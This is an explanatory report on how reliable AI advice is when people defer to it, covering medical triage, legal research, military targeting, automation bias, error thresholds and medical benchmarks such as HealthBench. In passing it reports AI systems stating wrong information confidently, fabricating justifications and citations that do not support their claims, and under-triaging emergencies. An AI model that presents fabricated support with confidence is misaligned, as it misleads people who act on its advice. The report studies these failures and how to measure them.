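# Measuring and reporting the reliability of AI advice that people are likely to follow

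## What does it mean to defer to AI advice, and why does reliability then matter more?

AI advice is a computer system's recommendation to a person about a question such as which illness fits a set of symptoms, whether a landlord must return a deposit, or which name on a list deserves a closer look. Much of it now comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text of their own. Some comes from other software that produces a score or an alert. A person defers to AI advice when they follow it without a check that could have changed their decision. Deference is ordinary and often sensible, since nobody can verify everything a doctor or a solicitor says. But people who defer act on the adviser's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

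Three cases show what this looks like in medicine, law and threat assessment.

A person defers to AI advice when they follow it. For example, someone with asthma who is breathing worse than usual might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital, and stay at home because it advises waiting. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool, gave this advice. When researchers in New York presented it with an asthma emergency, it included early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

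A lawyer with a filing due asks a research tool whether courts enforce a certain kind of clause. The answer is clearly written and has citations, but one of the cited judgments, though real, decides a different point. This is a hallucination, which means a false statement, or a citation that does not support the claim, presented as fact. Looking up the case name would not expose the error, so the lawyer would have to read the judgment, losing some of the time the tool saved.

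An intelligence analyst receives a list of names, each with a score for how likely the person is to belong to an armed group. The analyst can accept a name or remove it. The score may be based on more records than anyone could read in the time available, so the analyst often has little more than a hunch to check it against.

### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company encourages them to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider.

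About a third of American adults use AI for health, according to two polls from 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A few months earlier, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Use is growing quickly. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

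Professionals use AI more than the public does. The share of American physicians who use it in their practices rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from a survey of 1,692 physicians, who reported their own use. Estimates for lawyers vary. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 respondents, while the State Bar of Texas's *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) puts the figure for that state at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, and 63% of the attorneys who used AI used ChatGPT, about twice as many as used the leading tool built for lawyers.

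Members of the public also take legal problems to chatbots. Researchers at JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and a partner institute surveyed 3,287 people for the charity's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had faced a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it.

The evidence on threat assessment consists of accounts of particular systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, software the United States military uses to identify targets. A team of twenty using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

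None of these figures measures deference, and most people who ask a chatbot also ask somebody else. Only 6% of the chatbot users JUSTICE surveyed had used the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help. Chatbot users were, however, less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). In the first of the two KFF polls, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. A follow-up visit is an imperfect sign that they checked the advice, because it can come after the decision that mattered.

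*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, comes closest to counting how many people defer to AI advice. It reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider.

### Accuracy, reliability, trust and reliance

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on some set of questions. Reliability is stricter because it requires that accuracy hold when someone repeats a question, rewords it, or asks about a different kind of case. The difference matters most to people who defer to the advice, because they ask once, in their own words, about their own case, where the average accuracy may not hold. For example, a tool that is right about 95 patients in 100 could be wrong about the only five who were in danger.

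The test of ChatGPT Health shows such a gap. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But Mount Sinai reports that it recommended too little urgency in more than half of all the cases that physicians judged to need emergency care. A user impressed by its advice on a stroke could not tell from that how it handles worsening asthma.

Trust is how a user feels about an adviser, and reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on distinguishing the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI help. People can trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice. They can also rely on a system they distrust because they have nothing better.

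In the Gallup figures, people seem to rely on AI health information without trusting it much. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, and about a third distrusted it, yet 14% skipped a visit. So at least ten of every fourteen people who skipped a visit did not strongly trust the advice that led them to do so, though some may have trusted it moderately. A developer who surveyed only how users feel about the advice would badly misjudge how much the answers affect what people do.

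People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually end up with the right answer, but Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying and would accept the system's errors just as readily.

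### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The concept comes from research on aviation and healthcare and is much older than chatbots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine instead of examining the problem themselves.

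Deferring to automated advice produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert or recommendation. David Lyell and colleagues found both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescription mistakes. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and they acted on warnings that were clinically incorrect. Prescribing errors fell sharply when the warnings were correct, so the effect of going along with the software depended on whether it was right.

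Errors of commission happen outside experiments too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%.

An omission is harder to spot with a chatbot than with an alarm, because people know what an alarm is supposed to ring for. If a chatbot answers a question about a rash without mentioning that the patient's new medicine could be the cause, nothing in the answer shows that something is missing.

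Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct warning, by contrast, is unlikely to make the news. Kahn and colleagues think aversion gets less attention than it deserves, partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

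A user who lacks one bias doesn't necessarily have the other, since a careful user can have neither. The same user might also accept a wrong answer and later reject a right one.

### Why people defer

Time is the most obvious reason people defer to AI advice. Of the people who had used AI for health, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information was a major reason they used it. Some had no alternative, with 19% saying they could not afford to see a provider and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Targeting staff are short of time for other reasons, but a system that cuts hours of work to minutes also tends to make the people who review its output work faster.

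People mostly ask for advice on matters they cannot judge themselves. A KFF poll in May found that 56% of American adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly. Practice may have made these users better judges or only more comfortable, but the poll cannot show which because it measured only confidence.

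Then there is the wording. Language models produce fluent, assured text whether or not the content is right. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has studied decision support for military commanders, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. A wrong reading on an old instrument often looked wrong. A wrong paragraph reads like a right one, and the clues that people use on one another, such as hesitation, may be absent. (Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong is a separate matter.)

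A system's record of being right can make people more likely to miss its errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. The evidence on workload is mixed, since interruptions and harder tasks made no difference to automation bias in the prescribing experiment. The evidence on track record looks firmer. Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy.

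Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes slightly beyond the finding, which compares steady performance with uneven performance, so steadiness may explain part of the effect. People who occasionally see a system fail have a reason to keep checking it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, cites earlier research that fits this explanation, in which users who encountered system errors during a training session checked the system's output more afterwards. Either way, developers face a problem, because as a system becomes more dependable, its users become less likely to notice the errors that remain.

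### Why a human decision-maker is not enough

Hospitals, courts and armies commonly respond to worries about AI errors by keeping a person in charge. The software is then called a decision-support system, because it makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. This does not always prevent errors, since the clinicians who accepted the wrong electrocardiogram readings were formally in charge.

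To correct an error, a person must first notice it, which requires time, some information from outside the system, and a reason to look. Formal authority provides none of these and can even weaken the reason to look. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats both kinds of automation-bias error as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the professional's judgment to the system. When this happens, the professional still signs off, but without having formed an independent opinion.

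Sometimes people exercise judgment over how a system is used rather than over each case. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that generates potential targets, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, people made much of the decision when they chose a threshold. If that threshold is too low, someone who reviews one name at a time cannot easily correct for it.

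Human review can still be useful. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use such a system, and that operators train and qualify on it. Both steps would help reviewers. But Lyell and colleagues noted that the measures researchers had tried up to then, including ones meant to get people to verify advice, had had little success.

### Two quantities to measure

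A little algebra shows why reliability matters more as deference grows. Suppose each case has one right answer. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the advice is right, $r$ the share of right advice that the user accepts, and $c$ the share of wrong advice that the user catches and replaces with the right answer. The share of right decisions is then

$$D = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

A user who defers completely accepts everything, so $r = 1$, $c = 0$ and $D = a$, which means the decisions are right as often as the advice is. A user who checks everything perfectly has $r = c = 1$, so $D = 1$ however poor the advice is. Between these extremes, each percentage point of accuracy changes the share of right decisions by $r - c$ points, so accuracy matters more when the user catches fewer errors.

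The formula also shows that improving a tool may not reduce wrong decisions if its users check it less. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100, and its users accept all the right advice and catch half of the errors, leaving five wrong decisions. If a new version halves the errors to five, but the users are so impressed that they stop checking, there are still five wrong decisions. These numbers are invented, but Lyell and Coiera's finding is a reason to expect some movement in that direction.

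The quality of the advice and what users do with it therefore have to be measured by different methods. An auditor can measure quality without any users, by putting cases to the system and scoring the output against a reference answer, such as a panel's verdict or a known outcome. Measuring what users do with the advice takes experiments in which people receive both right and wrong advice, because $c$ can be observed only when the advice is wrong.

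## How accurate must advice be before it is reasonable to defer to it?

It is reasonable to defer to advice when following it is likely to turn out better than the user's best alternative. That depends on how often the advice is right, how well the user can check it, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and whom else the user could ask.

### When checking beats deferring

Suppose first that all mistakes are equally bad. The earlier formula for the share of right decisions, with $a$ for the accuracy of the advice and $c$ for the share of wrong advice that the user corrects, also shows when checking pays. People who check advice talk themselves out of some right answers, so let $o = 1 - r$ be the share of right advice that the user wrongly overrides. Final accuracy is then

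$$D = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

Subtracting $a$, the accuracy of complete deference, leaves $(1-a)c - a\,o$, so checking pays only when

$$(1-a)c > a\,o$$

In words, the errors that the user removes must outnumber the errors that the user adds.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 out of 100 cases. A user who checks every case corrects five of the ten errors but also overrides five of the 90 right answers. The user ends up with 85 right answers kept and five errors corrected, for a final accuracy of 90%, which is no better than accepting every answer without checking.

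Rearranging the condition gives $c/o > a/(1-a)$. If the advice is 90% accurate, the user must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99, so a user needs very good judgment to improve on the advice by checking it.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) considers a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong and is choosing between two options, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. If the advice is right 70% of the time and the user accepts 70% of it at random, the user's expected accuracy is only 58%. The paper shows that as long as the advice is better than chance, such a user cannot expect to do better than the advice by overriding it. Overriding works even less well with more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply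 the right one.

Real users can fall well short of the condition. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall verdict followed 69.8% of the right advice and corrected 41.9% of the wrong advice. By the formula, their final accuracy was about 63%, which is 12 points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. They overrode so much right advice that they would have had to correct about nine in ten errors to match the AI's accuracy. The result shows that adding a human check can make decisions worse, but it is weak evidence of how a radiologist would do, because the participants were amateur car buyers who got no feedback.

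### When better advice gets less checking

If users never override correct advice, the share of wrong decisions is $(1-a)(1-c)$. In the earlier example of the improved tool, $a$ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but $c$ fell from 0.5 to 0. The gain disappeared only because users stopped catching any errors. If they had still caught a quarter of them, fewer than four decisions per 100 would have been wrong, instead of five.

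Careful users have more to lose if they check a new tool's advice less closely. Suppose they caught eight in ten of the old tool's errors, which left two wrong decisions per 100. With the new tool, their decisions will be worse if they catch fewer than six errors in ten.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. When workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. When they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total performance. The model assumes this behaviour and the paper includes no measurements of actual workers, so it is unclear whether people really relax this much.

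Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, got a more reassuring answer using data from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. A ten-point increase in the model's accuracy raised reliance by only about two points, so in Tajima's simulation errors keep falling as accuracy rises.

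But those experiments defined reliance as overall agreement with the model, which is a poor guide to $c$. If a tool is right 95% of the time, users could stop catching errors altogether and their rate of agreement would rise by at most five points. Agreement can therefore grow slowly even when users catch far fewer of the tool's errors.

### Counting what errors cost

A missed emergency can kill someone, while a needless visit wastes an afternoon and some money, yet accuracy counts each as one error. Expected loss reflects the difference by multiplying the harm from each error by its probability.

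Let $p$ be the chance that a patient has an emergency, given that the tool has said to stay at home. Let $L_m$ be the loss from missing an emergency and $L_v$ the loss from a needless visit. Staying at home then has an expected loss of $p\,L_m$, and going to hospital has one of $(1-p)L_v$. Staying is the better choice only if

$$p < \frac{L_v}{L_v + L_m}$$

Suppose a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, an invented figure about which patients will differ. Staying at home is then reasonable only if the chance of an emergency is no more than 1 in 51, or about 2%, so advice to stay at home must be right at least 98% of the time to deserve deference. Advice to go is worth following even if only about one such warning in fifty is correct. The same tool can therefore deserve deference when it advises going but not when it advises waiting.

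Legal advice has a similar asymmetry. A tenant wrongly told that they have no claim may lose their deposit for good, while one wrongly told to see a solicitor loses a fee. In threat assessment, errors often harm someone other than the person deciding, such as a traveller whom officers detain or a family living next to a target. The analyst's view of an acceptable error rate is therefore a bad guide, and the rarity of real threats makes an acceptable rate even harder to calculate.

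Costs change the condition for checking too. If $L_w$ is the average loss from following wrong advice that the user could have corrected, $L_o$ the average loss from overriding right advice, and $k$ the cost of checking one case, checking pays when

$$(1-a)c\,L_w > a\,o\,L_o + k$$

In the example with 90% accuracy, suppose the five errors that the user corrected were missed emergencies and the five that the user introduced were needless visits. Checking was then well worth the effort, even though accuracy did not change. The amount of effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a data-labelling experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

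*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies this approach to experiments. It replaces accuracy with expected payoff and compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into a loss from following the advice too often or too seldom and a loss from failing to tell cases apart. Telling users to trust the tool more might fix the first loss but not the second.

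Some tests of medical AI already weigh errors by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test the patient needed.

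*IatroBench* (2026) scored the two kinds of harm separately for six models and found the same imbalance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 0.09 for harm from what it recommended and 1.13 for harm from what it left out. Someone who checked only whether each sentence was true would have passed most of those answers.

### Compared with what?

The accuracy of advice should be compared with that of whatever the user would otherwise do, which could be to rely on their own judgment, ask an expert they can reach in time, or do nothing. Advice that is wrong 10% of the time is worse than that of a nurse who is wrong 3% of the time, but better than a guess that is wrong 30% of the time.

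Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, so even the worst model they reported was better than inaction. That is a low bar, since few patients whose doctors are already writing to specialists would otherwise get no care. In their randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better management plans when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources. The physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, partly because they left out good recommendations the AI had made. On this evidence, a generalist with no specialist to ask has good reason to consult the tool. It is less clear that the generalist should simply copy its answer, because the study graded written plans and did not follow patients.

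Clinicians tend to compare AI with specialists. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% thought AI for disease screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought the same of AI that supports diagnosis. People may also want AI to make fewer mistakes than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll of 44 staff at a Danish radiology department, who on average would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans reading knee images but 6.8% from AI.

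There is a case for requiring AI to be more accurate than a specialist, because a flaw in a popular model can affect everyone who asks the same sort of question, while one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. But this requirement does not help people who cannot afford a provider or get an appointment.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared showing people an AI's answer with having a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decide when they disagreed. The second method was more accurate across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People who had already made up their minds seldom switched to the AI's answer when it was correct, whereas an independent second person tended to side with it. When a second person is available, good advice may therefore be more useful if the first person never sees it.

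### How a good average hides a bad group

Suppose a tool is right in 98% of 900 common cases and 50% of 100 unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 93.2%. A user who is right 80% of the time in both groups would make 200 errors alone, but only 68 by always deferring to the tool. In the unusual cases, however, deferring would increase the user's errors from 20 to 50. If an error in an unusual case does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as one in a common case, always deferring increases expected harm even though it improves accuracy.

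Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health found a gap of this kind between textbook emergencies and others. The groups of questions on which a model does badly need not follow medical categories, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model was right on only 46 of 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had right and made no statistically significant difference on the ones it had wrong. So poor advice does not always lower people's accuracy, at least when they see two possible answers and have to choose.

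One remedy is to defer to the system on common cases and look elsewhere for advice on unusual ones. This requires recognising an unusual case, which a patient often can't do. Someone with a rare and dangerous kind of chest pain, for example, may not be able to tell it from the ordinary kind. The system could instead decline unusual cases, if it can recognise them.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

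Developers sometimes support a claim of safety by saying that testing turned up no serious errors. How much this proves depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, this happens when $pn$ is about 3, so

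$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what drug safety researchers call the rule of three, if a problem never occurs in $n$ cases, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rate would have been bounded below 2.4 per 1,000. Similarly, a developer needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that an AI system makes such errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If one serious error occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the developer needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

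The rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and gender. If emergencies are one case in twenty, a random sample must contain about 60,000 cases to include 3,000 emergencies. An auditor can instead collect emergencies deliberately, which requires fewer cases, but must then report the result for emergencies separately rather than averaging it with results for other cases.

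It is hard to make vignettes, the short written cases used as test questions, independent of one another. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the same 100 cases. A model that misunderstands one case will probably misunderstand its variants. If a model made no severe errors on the whole benchmark, the cautious bound would be nearer 3 in 100 than 3 in 1,100.

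The graders also have to notice the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If graders spot only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The test cases must also resemble users' questions, because 3,000 answers with no serious errors are weak evidence of reliability if the test questions were clearer than the ones users ask.

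### When trust is warranted

Numbers like these can justify trust only if the trust depends on them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep a particular contract, held by someone who accepts the risk that it will not. The contract might be that its diagnoses are correct, or that it treats two groups equally well. A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness.

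The causal condition rules out some trust that happens to turn out well. Suppose a developer with a large budget builds both an accurate model and an attractive interface, and users trust the model because of the interface. They are right to expect good answers, but they would expect them just as much if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, secretly or openly changing the model's quality, and then measuring trust again; if it has not changed, it is unwarranted.

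Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the system reasons in a way the user recognises as sound, and extrinsic trust comes from its observed performance. A patient who knows no cardiology cannot judge the reasoning, however clearly the system explains it, so only extrinsic trust can be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as essentially trust in the evaluation. People who defer to medical AI are in effect deferring to whoever tested it, and they need the tests to have included enough realistic cases.

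Philosophers have asked the same question about human experts. One view, preemptionism, is that an expert's judgment should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. If the expert is more reliable than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. This is another form of the condition for checking, and it holds for users who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemptionism is especially risky with AI. Because a system has a good record, users may assume that it has already considered what they know. Lange would have users defer by default to systems of proven reliability, but withhold deference in four situations:

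- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Each of these covers cases where the advice is probably less accurate than its average, or where the user is unusually well placed to correct it. The last is the easiest for a layperson to apply. A patient who started a new medicine last week and didn't mention it has good reason to doubt the answer, and can also ask again. The first is much harder to apply, since users rarely know what a chatbot's developer validated. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard.

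*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and argues that high accuracy neither makes an AI system an expert nor obliges anyone to rely on it. This point matters more for a doctor or judge, who may owe other people reasons as well as a correct result, than for someone deciding whether to call an ambulance, who needs only to know which choice is likely to go better.

### Why no single threshold fits every user

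If a user cannot tell good advice from bad, and all errors are equally bad, it is reasonable to defer when the advice is more accurate than the user. Deferring to advice that is right 85% of the time would help a layperson who is right 60% of the time and harm a specialist who is right 95% of the time. People do not reliably follow this rule. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, some strong teams rejected too much correct advice and some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice.

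Tajima tried to quantify the differences. In the simulation, keeping errors below 10% required advice that was 89% accurate for novice nurses on complex tasks and 81% accurate for experienced nurses on simple ones. With a limit of 20%, the figures were 78% and 54%. These are illustrations more than standards, because Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity and took the data on reliance from people predicting speed dates. A second version of the model included the mistakes nurses made when they overrode the AI. If experienced nurses on simple tasks were right only 70% of the time on their own, no level of AI accuracy could bring errors below 10%, because the nurses made too many errors when they overrode it.

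*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with this eye condition cared much more about the error rate, and about whether the result was checked, than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. More educated patients tolerated more risk.

A hospital can limit a tool to the staff and tasks for which it is accurate enough, which is roughly what Tajima recommends. The developer of a public chatbot cannot do this, because it usually does not know whether a user is a cardiologist or a frightened teenager, or whether the user has anyone else to ask.

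## How is medical advice from AI tested, and how much does the test shape the result?

The accuracy of medical advice from AI is usually measured in a staged test, with doctors' judgments as the reference answers. The choice of cases, reference answers and scoring can change the result a great deal. In a 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health, researchers gave six other models the same four emergencies and scored the models as missing 17% or 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the cases and asked for the answers.

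### Cases and reference answers

The simplest tests of medical AI are exam papers, which are easy to mark, but strong models now do so well on some of them that the scores no longer separate one model from another. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran eight medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on the same eight models, and dropped three tests of medical knowledge for this reason. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate a model's ability. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) cites an experiment in which models beat physicians on questions about fictional medicine by picking up shallow cues.

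Many testers use vignettes or simulated conversations. A vignette can be easier than a real patient because its author has already decided which facts matter and put them in order, but it can also be harder because the system usually cannot ask about anything the author left out.

The tester then needs a reference answer, and doctors do not always agree on one. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked 50 clinicians to rate on a four-level scale how urgently the patients in 112 psychiatric vignettes needed care. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

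The three physicians who set the reference answers for the ChatGPT Health study had an agreement score of 0.90. Psychiatry may be harder to agree on. But the three also co-wrote the study, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement is good evidence that they read the guidelines the same way, but weaker evidence that a doctor outside the team would have chosen the same level.

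When doctors disagree, scoring against a single reference answer counts defensible advice as wrong. One remedy is to accept either of two neighbouring levels in borderline cases, as both studies did in at least part of their analysis.

### Rubrics and graders

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers that systems write in their own words, because no answer key can list every good reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. Some were generated, and others came from people trying to get models to make mistakes. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. One criterion might be that the answer tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries points, and the score is the share of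 the available points that the answer earns.

An answer can therefore earn most of its points and still leave out the one thing the patient needed to know, and a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. The score also depends on the rule for adding up points. In *InclusionMed*'s results for PhysicianBench, a test in which models carry out tasks in simulated patient records, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints. But a case counted as a success only if the model passed every checkpoint, and by that rule it succeeded in 62 cases out of 100.

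The choice of questions can affect the score even more. OpenAI published scores for the GPT-5 generation of models on three versions of HealthBench, and a developer could truthfully quote the score from any one of them. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2 on the full set, 46.2 on a set of difficult conversations and 95.7 on a version that used only criteria validated by at least two physicians. The older GPT-4o scored 32.0, 0.0 and 88.7.

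HealthBench used GPT-4.1 to grade answers because doctors cannot apply its 48,000 criteria every time a company releases a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, but a grader can meet it and still be consistently biased.

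*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a language bias in HealthBench, whose rubrics are in English. When the researchers asked a model questions in Spanish, answers in English often got higher grades than answers in Spanish. Translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. A developer who optimised for the score from the English rubrics could end up with a tool that answers Spanish speakers in English.

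Length can sway AI graders as well, so OpenAI's later benchmark adjusts for it. Grading may also be less reliable when a model grades itself or other models from the same company. *InclusionMed* includes a diagnostic test of 312 hospital cases, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grades and which supplies half of each model's reasoning score. The two top scorers for reasoning were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol itself. They may well be the best at diagnosis, but adding a grader from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

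### The worst of several answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Testers usually deal with this by running each case several times and averaging the scores. HealthBench also has a worst-of-$n$ score, which takes the lowest score among $n$ answers to each question and averages those scores across all the questions.

Suppose that answers are either good or bad, and let $q_i$ be the chance that the system answers question $i$ well. Over $m$ questions, the two scores are

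$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst-of-}n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i^{\,n}$$

Two tools can both average 90% but have very different worst-of-10 scores. If a tool always answers the same 90 questions in 100 well and always fails on the other ten, its worst-of-10 score is also 90%. If it instead has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question, its worst-of-10 score is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

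Someone who asks either tool a question once has a 10% risk of getting bad advice. With the second tool, the quality of the advice depends on chance, and a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether it is good. Asking again would often reveal the problem with the second tool, but not with the first, which makes the same mistake every time.

Worst-of-n is also useful when scores are graded. On average, the lowest-scoring of $n$ answers ranks about $1/(n+1)$ of the way up from the bottom of all the answers the system would give to that question. A worst-of-16 score therefore roughly indicates how good the advice is for the unluckiest one in 17 users, who are a very large number of people if the chatbot is popular.

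### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot. This version is free for verified American health professionals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The benchmark has 525 cases. In each, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, and a grader scores the reply against a rubric that physicians developed for that case.

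OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with unlimited time and internet access. Their replies scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1.

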